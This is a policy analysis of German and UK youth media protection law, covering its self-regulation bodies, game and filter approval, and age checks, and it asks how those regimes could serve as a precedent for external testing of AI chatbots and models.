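# Youth media protection law as a precedent for external testing of AI products

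## What youth media regulators do and what external testing of AI means

Youth media protection is the branch of law that keeps children and teenagers away from media and online services that adults may lawfully use. Germany's present system dates from 2003, and since 2020 the United Kingdom has had special rules for online services that children are likely to use. In both countries, public bodies examine products they did not make, judge them against a legal standard and can penalise the companies behind them. Since 2023 some of these bodies have also examined AI chatbots and image generators. They have reason to, since 84% of 12- to 19-year-olds in Germany use ChatGPT, up from 57% in 2024, according to survey figures in the *Bestandsaufnahme* (2026) of the Unabhängige Expertenkommission „Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt“, a stocktake by 18 independent experts.

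### Lawful for adults, restricted for minors

Much of this law restricts children's access to content that is legal for adults. A pornographic website, for example, can be legal and still break the rules because a twelve-year-old can open it. A regulator therefore has to judge both the product and the barrier that keeps children out, and a provider can often fix a violation by changing either one.

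The main German rulebook is a treaty among the 16 federal states. Gesetze Bayern's *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* (2002), the consolidated text on the Bavarian law portal, divides material into three tiers. The first may not be distributed to anyone and includes child sexual abuse imagery, incitement to hatred, and instructions for certain serious crimes. The second covers pornography and anything obviously likely to seriously harm a minor's development, which may go online only in a "closed user group" that the provider restricts to adults. The third covers less drastic material that could still impair the development of younger people. It is divided into age bands of 6, 12, 16 and 18, and the provider must ensure that children below the relevant age do not normally come across it.

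"Normally" is a modest standard. A provider can meet it with a technical barrier that makes access substantially harder, an age label that filter software can read, or a restriction on viewing hours. Material unsuitable for under-16s may run between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and material unsuitable for under-18s from 11 p.m. This is allowed even though some fifteen-year-olds are still awake at 10:30 p.m.

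The United Kingdom began with data protection. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, to write a code on age-appropriate design. This children's code, a set of 15 standards, took effect in September 2020 with a twelve-month transition period. The ICO's *Background to the Children's Code* explains that it governs how online services likely to be accessed by children handle children's data, even if the services are not aimed at children. Protection from harmful content came later, with the Online Safety Act 2023, which a different regulator, Ofcom, enforces.

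### Who does what

In Germany, each provider must first assess whether its own content could be a problem for minors, as the FSM, a self-regulatory body funded by online companies, tells its members. The centre jugendschutz.net then searches online services for violations and takes reports from the public. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes it as a joint institution of the federal government, the states and the state media authorities, with a brief that also covers whether services are designed suitably for children. The centre can alert a provider and inform the regulator, but it cannot impose fines.

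The KJM, a commission through which the 14 state media authorities act, decides on violations of the treaty. Under the treaty's section on the commission (Gesetze Bayern, *JMStV*), six of its ten expert members come from the media authorities, two have experience in technical youth protection and two represent the states' youth ministries; staff of broadcasters and online providers may not sit on it. The media authority responsible for the provider then carries out the decision, which can be a formal complaint, a prohibition or a fine. According to the KJM's *About us* page, if the company belongs to a recognised self-regulatory body such as the FSM and has kept to its rulings, sanctions are generally possible only where that body has overstepped its margin of assessment, the room for judgement that the law leaves it.

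The federal agency BzKJ separately keeps the list of media harmful to minors and, since 2021, has supervised the precautions of larger online services, such as reporting buttons and safe default settings. Its procedure is deliberately slow. The agency obtains a first assessment from jugendschutz.net and an opinion from the KJM, hears and advises the company, sets a deadline, and then issues an order. A company faces a fine only if it ignores the order. EU law has governed most of this area since 2024 and leaves supervision of the very largest platforms to the European Commission.

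| Regime | Who sets the standard | Who looks | Who decides | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German states' treaty | The 16 states; KJM and self-regulatory bodies agree technical requirements | jugendschutz.net, state media authorities | KJM; for members of a self-regulatory body, that body first | State media authorities |
| German federal and EU rules on platforms' precautions | Federal and EU lawmakers | BzKJ, with jugendschutz.net | BzKJ, after an opinion from the KJM | BzKJ; for the largest platforms, the European Commission |
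| UK children's code | Parliament; ICO writes the code | ICO | ICO | ICO |
| UK Online Safety Act | Parliament; Ofcom writes codes of practice | Ofcom | Ofcom | Ofcom |

In Britain, one body examines services, decides cases and imposes penalties, while Germany divides these tasks among several bodies. Each handover between them takes time, but the division lets a specialist team become very good at examining services without having to act as a court or a police force, provided that a body with enforcement powers acts on the team's findings.

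### Content harm and usage risk

Youth protection began with content harm, which is damage from what a child sees, hears or reads. A brutal video is the same on any website, and an examiner can judge it by watching it. Usage risk instead arises from how a service works, for example when strangers can send messages, a game is designed to get players to spend money, or an endless feed makes it hard to stop scrolling.

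The BzKJ's *Criteria for examining the suitability and effectiveness of precautionary measures* (2023) divide risks slightly more finely, into exposure to harmful content, interaction with harmful people (such as adults who groom children for abuse), and risks in a service's design and a child's pattern of use (such as cost traps, simulated gambling and excessive use). They use the term "usage risk" only for the last group. In its broader sense, the term also covers grooming, because both grooming and cost traps depend on the service's functions rather than on any fixed piece of content.

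The states' treaty now also allows age ratings to take account of contact functions, purchases, gambling-like mechanisms, features that encourage excessive use, and the sharing of user data without consent. A feature counts only if it is a permanent part of the product and a concrete forecast shows a considerable risk.

The distinction determines what an examiner has to do. Many design faults are easy to find. Under the BzKJ's criteria, a user must be able to reach the reporting function in no more than two clicks, and search engines must not be able to find a minor's profile. Anyone with a new account can check both in an afternoon. Excessive use is harder to find because no single screen shows it. The Expertenkommission considers checks on content insufficient for a further reason: supervisors cannot keep up with the amount of problematic material online unless the services themselves have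 protective structures.

Companion chatbots play a character and invite continuing personal conversation. The media law researcher Stephan Dreyer, in a chapter of Weßel and von Gross's *Aufwachsen mit KI* (2026), sees their main danger in the relationship rather than in individual statements. The user grows attached to and dependent on a partner that never gets tired and has no needs of its own, so the limits that other people set in a friendship are missing. An examiner could read every message in such a conversation, find nothing objectionable and still miss the harm. Chatbots can also produce harmful content, which a test designed for relationship harms may easily miss. The *Jahresbericht 2025* of jugendschutz.net records character bots that communicated in sexualised ways.

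### Three levels of access

External testing is the examination of a product by someone other than its maker, with or without the maker's cooperation. For AI, what an examiner can find out depends heavily on their access, which can be divided into three levels.

The lowest level of access is to the public product. The examiner opens an account and uses the service as a customer would, and may run a persona test by posing as a particular kind of user, such as a 13-year-old. Under the German treaty text at Gesetze Bayern, providers must give supervisors free access to their offerings and can be fined up to €500,000 for blocking them or making access harder. The examiner sees the product exactly as a child would, with its filters and age checks in place, but can't tell how often bad answers occur across all users or why they occur.

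Access to documents fills some of that gap. A regulator can demand the maker's risk assessments, internal test results, complaint records or a description of the safety filters. The German treaty includes a simple version of this power, requiring providers to tell the responsible media authority what they offer and what they have done to protect minors. Documents can reveal patterns that no outsider could find by chatting with the product. But the maker wrote them, and a regulator can hardly ask for a test result it does not suspect exists.

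With direct access, the examiner works on the model itself or inside the maker's systems. That could mean running thousands of automated conversations with the product's filters switched off, reading usage logs, or studying the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. The treaty's section on information grants no such power, though EU law now gives the European Commission one over AI models. The omission made sense for the products the states had in mind, such as films, because everything in a film that could disturb a child is on the screen.

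The kind of access a tester needs depends on the risk, so more access does not always produce better evidence. Testing whether a 13-year-old can draw a companion chatbot into sexual role play requires the finished service, because a test of the bare model would leave out the safeguards that are supposed to prevent it. A customer account, however, reveals very little about what a model could do if someone removed those safeguards.

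### Why a chatbot is harder to examine than a film

Suppose a committee watches a film, debates it and votes on whether it is suitable from the age of 12. Every child who later sees the film sees what the committee saw. The German treaty relies on this when it applies the rating of one work to any other work with essentially the same content.

Suppose an examiner wants to know how a chatbot answers a teenager who asks how to lose five kilos before the summer. The chatbot might give an adult a diet plan. It might give a user who has mentioned being 13 a gentle warning and suggest talking to a doctor, or it might not, depending on what else came up in the conversation. If the examiner types the same question again, the answer may differ, because most chatbots generate their words partly at random. If the company installs a new version of the model a month later, the examiner's notes will describe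 the old version, not the one in use.

Because a chatbot's answers vary randomly, a small test can easily miss a dangerous one. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a hundred, an examiner who holds 20 separate conversations has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one dangerous answer, the examiner needs about 300 conversations for a single question, persona and version. Yet if 100,000 teenagers ask that question, about a thousand will get a dangerous answer.

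One bad transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot can produce a harmful answer. But an examiner who finds no harmful answers has learned much less than the film committee did. How much a clean result shows depends on how many conversations the examiner held and with which personas, and the result also goes out of date.

### When a precedent carries over

Youth protection can offer AI oversight a power, such as the duty not to lock supervisors out; a method, such as the persona test; or a warning, such as the country-of-origin principle. This EU rule leaves an online service mainly to the authorities of the member state where it has its seat, so German regulators have often faced services that German children use but another country supervises.

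Each of these precedents is relevant to AI only if the conditions under which it worked or failed also hold there. Free access for supervisors is valuable when the danger appears in ordinary use. A persona test is informative if the harm appears within a conversation that an examiner can realistically have, and if the service treats the examiner as it would treat a child. The trouble with foreign providers will recur if the makers of AI systems are also beyond the regulator's reach and the law again leaves them to somebody else.

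The two kinds of oversight also differ in purpose. Lawmakers built the youth protection regimes mainly to address harm to minors from products already on the market, and the KJM as a rule acts only after a programme or service has reached the public. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can do many different things and are built into many products. Their overseers also worry about dangers to everyone, such as help with a cyberattack, and about dangers before release, while a model is running only inside the company that made it. An age check does not stop an adult from misusing a model, and a barrier that normally works is little reassurance where a single failure could be a disaster.

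Youth media protection and external AI testing partly overlap. The treaty's absolute bans protect adults as well as children and cover, among other things, instructions for serious crimes. Youth protection also includes some examination before use. Broadcasters can submit a programme to a self-regulatory body before airing it, and German bodies assess age-check systems and filter software on request.

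## Germany's co-regulation from 2003

Before 2003, Germany's rules for keeping violent films from children depended on how the film was distributed. Television fell under the states' broadcasting treaty and video cassettes under federal law. Websites fell under federal law if they counted as "teleservices" and under a separate state treaty if they counted as "media services". The media lawyer Murad Erdemir writes in *Die Kommission für Jugendmedienschutz der Landesmedienanstalten* (2006) that teleservices and media services were hard to tell apart in practice.

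The youth media protection treaty, in force since 1 April 2003, gave broadcasting and the internet a single set of rules. In the *Amtliche Begründung zum Staatsvertrag über den Schutz der Menschenwürde und den Jugendschutz*, published by Medienanstalt Hessen, the states explained that the same content could increasingly travel over any technical route and that supervision was split among too many authorities. The federal government therefore withdrew its youth protection rules for online services but kept responsibility for films, cassettes and CD-ROMs. The states took over the rest and created the KJM to decide cases uniformly across the country. Supervision was not fully unified, since public broadcasters must follow the same content rules but answer to their own boards. Erdemir objected that their violations usually went unpunished, while a private broadcaster risked a fine of up to €500,000.

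When the states created the new central regulator, the KJM, they also made a large concession to industry. They left most of the checking to self-regulatory bodies that companies pay for, and limited the KJM's power to overrule them. German lawyers call this form of co-regulation "regulated self-regulation". The states regarded it as new legislative ground. According to the reasons published by Medienanstalt Hessen, they planned to review the concession after three years, though the treaty as a whole would be reviewed after five, and they reserved the right to cancel the concession while keeping the rest of the treaty in force.

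### What each class of content demands

How much a self-regulatory body may decide depends on the class of content. The treaty text at Gesetze Bayern and the official reasons together give this picture:

| Class of content | What the provider must do | Can a self-regulatory body's ruling protect the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Banned outright, such as incitement to hatred | Not distribute it, even to adults | No |
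| For adults only, such as ordinary pornography | Keep it off television; online, admit only adults | Yes, within the margin of assessment |
| Harmful to development below a certain age, such as a frightening film | Ensure that children below that age do not normally come across it | Yes, within the margin of assessment |

A provider can violate an outright ban through carelessness, whereas the corresponding crimes usually require intent, as Erdemir points out. The adults-only class requires a strong barrier. In June 2003 the KJM decided that a provider must check each customer's identity in person at least once and then authenticate the customer at every visit. A PIN can be enough for the third class. An online provider that challenges an order in the first two classes must obey it in the meantime, because an objection or lawsuit does not suspend the order.

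Companies whose commercial websites carry content that could harm or impair minors must also appoint a youth protection officer, who advises the company and has a say when it plans or buys content. A company with fewer than 50 employees, or whose website gets fewer than ten million visits a month, can instead join a self-regulatory body and have it do this job, which gives small companies one reason to join.

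### How a private body gets recognised

Anyone can found a self-regulatory body, but only recognition by the KJM gives its rulings legal weight. For recognition, the treaty (at Gesetze Bayern) requires examiners who are independent and competent, and they must include people from groups concerned with youth protection; the states had churches in mind, among others. Many providers must fund the body. It needs written standards that lead to effective protection in practice, a complaints office, and rules of procedure that set out what it examines and how it can punish members. It must hear a company before ruling and give its reasons in writing. Youth welfare organisations designated by state law, not only the company, must be able to request a review of a decision.

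A body that meets these conditions is entitled to recognition, so the KJM cannot refuse it merely because the KJM would prefer to do the work itself. The KJM can revoke recognition, wholly or in part, if the body no longer meets the conditions or its decisions no longer comply with the law. The original treaty limited recognition to four years at a time, with renewals, but the current text has no such limit. The KJM therefore has to justify withdrawing recognition, whereas previously it could wait for the body to apply for renewal.

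The television industry's body, the FSF, obtained recognition in June 2003. The FSM had existed since 1997, according to its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf der Rundfunkkommission der Länder für einen „Medienstaatsvertrag“* (2019), but the KJM at first recognised it only provisionally, in November 2004. Erdemir reports that the FSM had to document its examinations and keep the KJM informed of current proceedings as conditions of this provisional recognition. Full recognition followed in October 2005. Two more bodies, from the film and games industries, have since obtained recognition for their online work.

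### One complaint, handled twice

Suppose a company in Leipzig runs a website of short horror films. In one, a masked man stalks a family through their house. The company considers the film suitable from age 12 and shows it all day without any barrier. A mother complains to jugendschutz.net that her 12-year-old has hardly slept since watching it.

If the company belongs to no self-regulatory body, jugendschutz.net alerts it to the possible violation and informs the KJM. The company can put the film behind a barrier, and the matter may end there. If it refuses, the media authority of Saxony hears its side. A group of examiners may then prepare a recommendation. A small committee of the KJM decides the case if its members are unanimous, and otherwise the full commission votes. If the KJM finds the film unsuitable for anyone under 16, the Saxon authority must act on that finding, for example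 with a formal complaint or a fine. The company can then only challenge the decision.

If the company belongs to the FSM, jugendschutz.net must send its notice to the FSM first. The FSM has one week to open proceedings and confirm that it has done so. If it does nothing, jugendschutz.net informs the KJM. The FSM's examiners watch the film, hear the company and conclude that it is suitable from age 12 if a warning appears before it starts, so the company adds one. The KJM still thinks the right age is 16, but it may act only if the FSM's decision falls outside the margin of assessment. Competent examiners disagree about how much fear a 12-year-old can cope with, so the decision is within that margin. The film stays online and the company pays nothing.

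The protection has limits. The KJM could step in if the FSM's examiners had watched a shortened version of the film by mistake, because they would have decided on wrong facts. Erdemir lists other errors that exceed the margin: a procedural mistake that affected the result, a misreading of the law, or disregard for generally accepted standards of judgement. A failure to decide can exceed it too. The company also has to follow the ruling it receives. Membership would not have protected the company if the film had incited hatred against a minority, because the margin does not cover content that the treaty bans outright.

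In borderline cases, a member of a recognised body can rely on examiners whom its own industry pays, while a non-member is subject to the KJM's judgement. The states intended this difference to reward companies that submit to such a body's decisions and penalties. They also require the KJM, the media authorities and jugendschutz.net to tell any provider they accuse of a violation about membership and its legal consequences.

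Broadcasters get the same benefit as websites, but on stricter terms. A television channel must normally have submitted the programme to the body before broadcast and followed its instructions. Live programmes are an exception because they cannot be submitted in advance. A website only has to join, and the body usually judges its content after it has appeared. The states' reason for the later review was that online material is generally already public when somebody notices it.

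The margin also limits the KJM's ability to set general rules. In July 2004 the KJM decided that shows presenting cosmetic surgery as entertainment should generally not air before 11 p.m. Erdemir agreed with its view of the shows but pointed out that it still had to judge each programme separately, because the FSF had the right to reach a different but defensible conclusion about a particular one.

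### Who appoints and pays the KJM

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects the freedom of broadcasting and forbids censorship. These protections require media supervision to be independent of the state, because a government that can punish broadcasters for harmful programmes could also punish them for critical ones. The 2003 treaty extended this independent supervision to online media by putting the internet under the KJM.

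The original KJM had twelve members: six directors of the state media authorities, four members from the states' youth ministries and two from the federal youth ministry. In their reasons, available from Medienanstalt Hessen, the states argued that spreading appointments across so many institutions kept any single government from controlling the outcome. A media authority director chairs the commission and breaks ties. Members serve for five years and take no instructions. The KJM's *11. Tätigkeitsbericht*, its activity report for March 2023 to February 2025, still shows a twelve-member commission. The latest version of the treaty cuts it to ten and leaves the federal government with one non-voting advisory member.

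The KJM's independence from state governments was weaker in its funding. In 2003 its work on broadcasting was funded from the media authorities' share of the broadcasting licence fee, which did not pass through a government budget. Its work on online services was funded from the states' general budgets. The government office of the state where the KJM had its seat had to approve that part of its financial plan after consulting the other states. Governments could not tell the commission how to decide a case about a website, but they could influence how many such cases it could afford to examine. The treaty now requires the states and the media authorities to finance jugendschutz.net jointly, and guarantees the centre's professional and budgetary independence.

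### Whether the bargain has worked

The states reasonably hoped that the self-regulatory bodies would provide expert judgement and reduce the KJM's workload. The commission's members do the job alongside their main posts, and by mid-2006, after three years, it had reached final decisions in about 300 cases. Erdemir thought that its preparatory groups had become indispensable and that the commission would work noticeably faster if the groups could decide clear cases themselves. A private body can employ examiners who look at online services every day. Its involvement also suits the constitution, because an overly harsh film rating from a private body is at least not state censorship.

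The Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute in Hamburg, evaluated regulated self-regulation and concluded that it had proved itself but could work only if companies had enough incentive to take part. This was a concern because some companies with extensive online services were very reluctant to join the recognised body. Membership protects companies from the regulator, so those that expect little regulatory trouble gain little by paying to join.

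The providers who cause the most trouble may have no interest in joining an industry association. Most of the online cases the KJM decided between 2023 and 2025 concerned political extremism, much of it on social networks, video platforms, personal websites and blogs. Someone who uses a blog to deny the Holocaust is unlikely to apply for membership, and the margin would not protect such a post anyway. Co-regulation can raise standards among companies that want to stay within the law, and it may give the regulator more time to pursue the others, but it cannot replace that enforcement.

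Industry funding also raises the worry that examiners will go easy on the companies that pay them. The treaty counters this with its rules on independent examiners, a large number of funders and appeals by youth welfare organisations. It is hard to tell from the available figures whether these rules have been enough. The KJM reports that it examined 120 age ratings by the FSF in the two years to February 2025 and confirmed every one. But the treaty has the KJM apply the same restricted test as in a complaint, which is whether the FSF stayed within its margin, not whether the KJM would have chosen the same age. The KJM could therefore have confirmed all 120 ratings even if the FSF had been slightly too lenient each time.

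A better test would have the KJM's examiners rate a random sample of the same films without knowing the FSF's result. If the two groups disagreed equally often in both directions, the margin would be allowing for honest differences of opinion, but if the industry's examiners nearly always chose the lower age, it would be allowing leniency. The treaty's current evaluation clause does not require such a test. It covers newer rules on labelling, operating systems and apps, but not the concession of 2003.

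### The same bargain for an AI developer

In February 2024 the KJM invited all four self-regulatory bodies to a workshop on generative AI, where they discussed a legal opinion on AI and the treaty, their own experience with the technology, and its uses and dangers for youth protection. If a chatbot provider that falls under the treaty joined the FSM, a complaint about its chatbot would take the same route as the one about the horror film. The protection would be narrow, because the FSM's margin binds only the authorities that enforce the treaty, and the Expertenkommission describes the EU's AI Act as product law that applies alongside the treaty without displacing it.

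A legislature could still adapt the German system to general-purpose AI. A developer would submit its models to a recognised private evaluator. As long as the developer followed the evaluator's rulings, the state could penalise it only if the evaluator had made a serious mistake. There is a good case for trying this, because expertise in testing AI models is scarce and governments may find it easier to supervise a few good evaluators than to match their expertise. But the German system relies on conditions that would be harder to meet for general-purpose AI.

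Funding is one of them. If 40 companies pay equal shares, a body that offends one risks 2.5% of its income. If five developers pay equal shares, it risks 20%, and it may also lose the only customer with a particular kind of model. This pressure would be weaker if developers had to pay a levy whichever evaluator examined them, or if the regulator assigned the evaluator.

The regulator can correct an evaluator's serious mistakes only if it can check the facts. If the FSM misjudges a horror film, the KJM can watch the same film. If an evaluator reports that an AI model cannot give useful help with a cyberattack, the regulator may need direct access to the model to repeat the tests, and the treaty does not grant it. According to the reasons for the treaty at Medienanstalt Hessen, providers must give the authorities insight into technical processes but do not have to let them onto their premises.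 For AI, legal protection would therefore have to come with direct access for the regulator, at least to a sample of the models that evaluators have passed.

The margin was made for judgements on which sensible people differ and where a mistake does limited damage, such as letting a few children see a film two years too early. Some questions about AI are comparable, such as how romantic a chatbot may be with a 16-year-old. The margin is less suited to deciding whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because that is mainly a question of fact and a wrong answer could lead to many deaths. The treaty already excludes its gravest category of content from the arrangement, and an AI law could do the same for the most dangerous capabilities. A favourable report from a private evaluator would then count as evidence but would not bind the regulator.

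The television rule is the better model for the timing of tests. If a developer earned protection simply by joining a self-regulation body, as a website does, it could release a model and have it examined after a complaint. For dangers that arise before or at release, protection should depend on prior examination and cover only the version that the evaluator tested.

German lawmakers also considered terms far more favourable to providers. A working draft of December 2009, the *Arbeitsentwurf JMStV* (2010), would have required certain providers to prove that they had taken sufficient measures to keep content harmful to younger users out of their services. It would have accepted a provider's submission to the code of conduct of a recognised body as complete proof. The draft never became law. Under the treaty as it stands, a company can rely on a private body's decision only if the body has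 at least looked at the disputed content and the decision is defensible. AI developers can also sign codes of conduct, and a law that accepted a signature as proof of safety would protect them even if nobody had tested their models.

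## Approval of games, filters and age checks before use

The KJM usually judges a website after it has gone online, but examiners can examine games on disc, filter software and age-check systems before they are used. Their approval affects what shops may sell to children or what websites may show them. These procedures are the closest in German youth protection to testing an AI model before release.

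### How the USK tests a game

The USK, the games industry's self-regulatory body, rates games that publishers sell on discs and other physical media. It has one office, in Berlin, with 14 permanent employees and up to eight honorary testers.

The content a player sees in a game depends on their choices, so a USK tester plays it, writes a report and presents it to a committee. When the games magazine GameStar described the process in 2010, the longest test had taken 104 hours. Role-playing games such as *Dragon Age* were especially laborious to test because they offer so many decisions. Marek Brunner of the USK told the magazine that testers always played the most evil character in such games because they often had to behave viciously to see everything relevant to youth protection.

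The committee cannot spend 104 hours on each game, so it relies on the tester to pick the right scenes. In 2010 its chair was one of two permanent representatives of the state youth authorities, and four experts from a pool of 56 advised the chair. The industry body organises the test. State representatives still issue the rating, on the recommendation of independent experts, according to the parents' guide Elternguide.online. An FSM ruling on a website does not need a state official's approval, and the KJM can correct it only if the FSM oversteps its margin of assessment.

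The USK's *Standard Procedure* (2019) requires publishers to submit the complete game with its manual, a walkthrough and any cheats, which can help testers quickly reach parts that might take an ordinary player days. For a multiplayer game, the publisher must also supply a way to test that mode, such as extra accounts, along with video footage and a detailed description. The USK then has at most 20 working days, or 12 or 7 in its faster procedures. At eight hours a day, playing a 104-hour game would take a tester 13 working days.

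### What the reviewers of "Hot Coffee" never saw

Rockstar, the developer of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, built a sex scene that the player could control, then decided not to use it. The developers disabled the scene but left it on the disc. The game came out in October 2004 with an M rating, for players aged 17 and over, from the US rating board, the ESRB. At the time, the board's reviewers relied on a questionnaire and on video footage put together by the publisher, and did not play the games themselves. In June 2005 a Dutch programmer released a small modification called Hot Coffee, which re-enabled the scene in the PC version. Players soon found ways to unlock it on consoles too.

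In July 2005 the ESRB changed the rating of Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas from M to "adults only" because of a hidden sex scene. This raised the minimum age by just one year, but large American retailers generally refused to stock adults-only games, so they stopped selling it. The publisher, Take-Two, had to produce a version without the scene to get the M rating back. The ESRB then began requiring publishers to disclose relevant content on a disc even if players could not reach it in normal play.

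A tester could not have prevented the mistake by playing the game, even for 104 hours as the most evil character, because no choice in the unmodified game led to the scene. Someone would have had to search the files on the disc, or the publisher would have had to mention the scene. The USK's demand for the complete game and its cheats is therefore as important as the time its testers spend playing.

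A general-purpose AI model can also have abilities that its safeguards hide from ordinary users. Outsiders sometimes bring them out with clever prompts or, if they have the model's weights, by training it further. But a duty of disclosure is less effective for AI than for games. Rockstar's programmers had made the scene, so the company could have disclosed it. Nobody programs a model's abilities one by one, and its developer may not know about all of them. Rules for AI would therefore also have to require developers to search for dangerous abilities, and examiners would need to know how thoroughly they had searched.

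### Rating how a game works

A reform of the federal Youth Protection Act in May 2021 extended game ratings to cover usage risks. The USK has applied the new rating rules since 1 January 2023, and its guiding criteria (USK, 2022) now have a section on children's "personal integrity" alongside the one on the effects of content.

The USK may give a farming game with no disturbing images a notice about "pressure to play excessively" if the crops die whenever the player stays away for a day and the game sends phone alerts to warn of it. The USK also warns of chat functions that lack reporting or blocking options and of features that reveal a player's real name. These notices appear with the age rating, so parents can learn about risks that the pictures on the box don't show.

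In die medienanstalten's *Stellungnahme der Medienanstalten zum Entwurf zur Reform des Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrages*, a joint statement on a November 2023 draft, the 14 state media authorities argued that a notice about such risks was not enough. They wanted the risks to count towards the age rating for online services too, as federal law already allowed for games. The states agreed, and the treaty has permitted this since December 2025.

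Testers depend on the publisher even more for usage risks than for content, because before release there may be no strangers in the chat and nothing for sale in the shop. The USK therefore asks how the publisher plans to design communication, purchases, gambling-like mechanisms, location sharing, push messages and penalties for not playing. Its examples do not include AI functions. It defines in-game purchases in detail. A season pass counts even if the player buys it in an outside shop that the game's menu does not link to, but a soundtrack does not. Without such definitions, two honest publishers could give different answers about the same feature.

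### Ratings by questionnaire

Human testers cannot play every app in an app store. The USK therefore also takes part in the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC). In the IARC system, the developer fills out a questionnaire about the app, and software turns the answers into an age rating by fixed if-then rules. This is fast and cheap, and identical answers get the same rating, but nobody outside the company has to open the app before it is rated.

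The media authorities complained that the only widely used automated system rated many social media apps as suitable from age 12, while the same services carried an 18 label when opened in a browser. The content was identical, and a likely explanation for the different ratings is that providers have different incentives in the two places. An 18 label in a browser satisfies the law, and providers lose few visitors because only devices with a filter react to it, whereas a high rating in an app store can lose them young customers.

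Under the current text of the treaty, published by Thuringia's media authority, a broadcaster or website may sometimes rely on a rating that a recognised body has already given a work, even if the official rating under federal law is stricter. It may not do so if the body's rating came entirely from an automated system.

Yet the treaty is about to make automated ratings much more important. Under the new rules, operating systems that children commonly use must let parents set an age and must block apps rated above it unless the parents unlock them individually. The ratings will come from an automated system that the KJM has recognised. Operating system providers can face fines of up to €2 million, four times the maximum for most other violations of the treaty. The rules take effect one year after the KJM announces which operating systems they cover, but systems already in production have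 up to three years.

Even an honest developer of an AI chatbot would struggle with a questionnaire. A game developer can check whether a game contains sexual scenes by looking through its contents. A chatbot developer can say what the rules forbid and how often the chatbot broke them in tests, but answering "yes" or "no" would be misleading. A questionnaire could still record plain facts, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, plays romantic characters or sends messages unprompted.

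### The dispute over the JusProg filter

JusProg is filter software that parents can install on a child's device. It reads age labels that websites carry in a small file and blocks sites unsuitable for the child. The treaty also requires such programs to detect harmful content without relying on labels, as accurately as current technology allows.

Approval of a filter benefits websites as well as parents. Once an approved filter exists, a website with material unsuitable for under-18s can meet its legal duty by adding a label that the filter can read, instead of checking visitors' ages or showing the material only after 11 p.m. The label meets the duty for all visitors, including children whose parents do not know about the filter.

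In 2019 the FSM judged JusProg suitable. On 15 May the KJM unanimously declared this assessment void with immediate effect. The KJM's *Beurteilung der FSM zur Eignung von „JusProg“ als Jugendschutzprogramm ist unwirksam* (2019) explains that the software worked only on Windows PCs with the Chrome browser, so it missed a large part of children's media use, while websites had full legal protection everywhere. The mobile devices that children used most could not read the labels. In the KJM's view, the FSM should have taken this into account. Websites that had relied on labels now needed restricted hours or another technical barrier.

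The FSM sued on 31 May and asked the Berlin Administrative Court for interim relief, which it got on 28 August. According to Medienanstalt Rheinland-Pfalz's *Factsheet JusProg Eilentscheidung* (2019), the court considered the treaty's structure and purpose and found no requirement that a filter work across platforms. Henrich (2019) explains in *Administrative Court suspends KJM decision on 'JusProg' youth protection system* that the treaty required access graded by age, up-to-date recognition of content, ease of use and independent use by the customer, but did not mention more than one operating system. The FSM had therefore stayed within its margin of assessment, and the KJM's decision was unlawful.

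The ruling restored the approval only while the lawsuit continued, and the case was still open when the KJM completed its activity report for the period to February 2021. By then JusProg had versions for iOS and Android as well as Windows, and the FSM had approved all three. In *FSM-Eignungsprüfung von „JusProg“ ist rechtlich unbedenklich* (2021), the KJM accepted the new approval and credited its own intervention with the improvement. It added that the filter still could not protect children inside apps or from constantly changing social media content, where they spent most of their time online.

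The court had good reasons for its decision, because software makers and private examiners need to know the criteria in advance, and every approval is uncertain if a regulator can add criteria afterwards. But the KJM was right about the consequences, since a test of one browser on one operating system had relieved websites of their duties towards children on every device. The treaty was at fault for granting such a broad legal benefit on the basis of a narrow test.

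The states have only partly corrected this weakness. The media authorities cited a 2022 survey, initiated by the FSM, in which only a quarter of parents used a service's own child protection functions or separate filter software, and proposed that an age label should no longer be enough for material unsuitable for under-18s. The current treaty still allows providers to rely on a label alone for such material, and still does not require filters to work across platforms. The states have relied on the new duties for operating systems instead.

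An AI law could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose an evaluator tests a model inside the developer's own chatbot, with all its filters on, and finds it safe for teenagers. If the approval protects every company that builds the model into a toy or a companion app, it covers products nobody has tested. The legal protection should extend only to the configuration the evaluator examined, or the evaluator should have to test the other ways companies will use the model.

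### Proving age with an identity document

Pornography and other adults-only material still require the KJM's two steps of identification and authentication, as a label is not enough. The KJM's *9. Tätigkeitsbericht* (2021) explains what these steps mean in practice.

Customers normally identify themselves by showing an official identity document in person. Trained staff at a post office, bank, mobile phone shop or lottery outlet can check it. A website can also use a check that a bank made when the customer opened an account. The KJM now accepts video calls under certain conditions, as well as software that reads the document and compares its photo with the customer's face. The software must confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. Nect, for example, shows two random words and checks whether the customer's lips move correctly as they read the words aloud. Other systems ask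 customers to move their faces towards the camera.

Authentication is meant to stop an adult from passing access to a teenager. A password alone is easy to share. The KJM accepts an individual password if, for example, it works only on a particular device or if sharing it could cost the owner a lot of money. A fingerprint or face scan at each visit is another option.

Providers do not need the KJM's approval for an age check, but approval gives them legal certainty. The commission had approved more than 100 systems by February 2025, according to its latest activity report. It also assesses individual modules, so a website can combine an identification module from one company with an authentication module from another. This saves a lot of repeated work. But the KJM assesses concepts, so its approval does not ensure that a website will install the system correctly. Since December 2025, providers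 have also been able to submit age checks to recognised self-regulatory bodies, which apply requirements agreed with the KJM.

### Estimating age from a face

In May 2022 the KJM first approved systems that estimate a person's age from their face without an identity document. Developers train these systems by machine learning on biometric features. The estimates are inexact, so the software will estimate some 16-year-olds to be 18 and some 20-year-olds to be 17. A safety buffer reduces the risk of admitting minors by setting the pass mark above the legal age. With a five-year buffer, for example, the software must estimate a person to be at least 23 before they can access adult material.

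The effect of a higher threshold is easy to calculate if age estimates are right on average and their errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). With an assumed standard deviation of 2.5 years, about two-thirds of estimates fall within 2.5 years of the true age. A 16-year-old passes a threshold of 18 if the software overestimates their age by at least two years, or 0.8 standard deviations, which happens about 21% of the time. To pass a threshold of 23, the same teenager needs an overestimate of at least seven years, or 2.8 standard deviations, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

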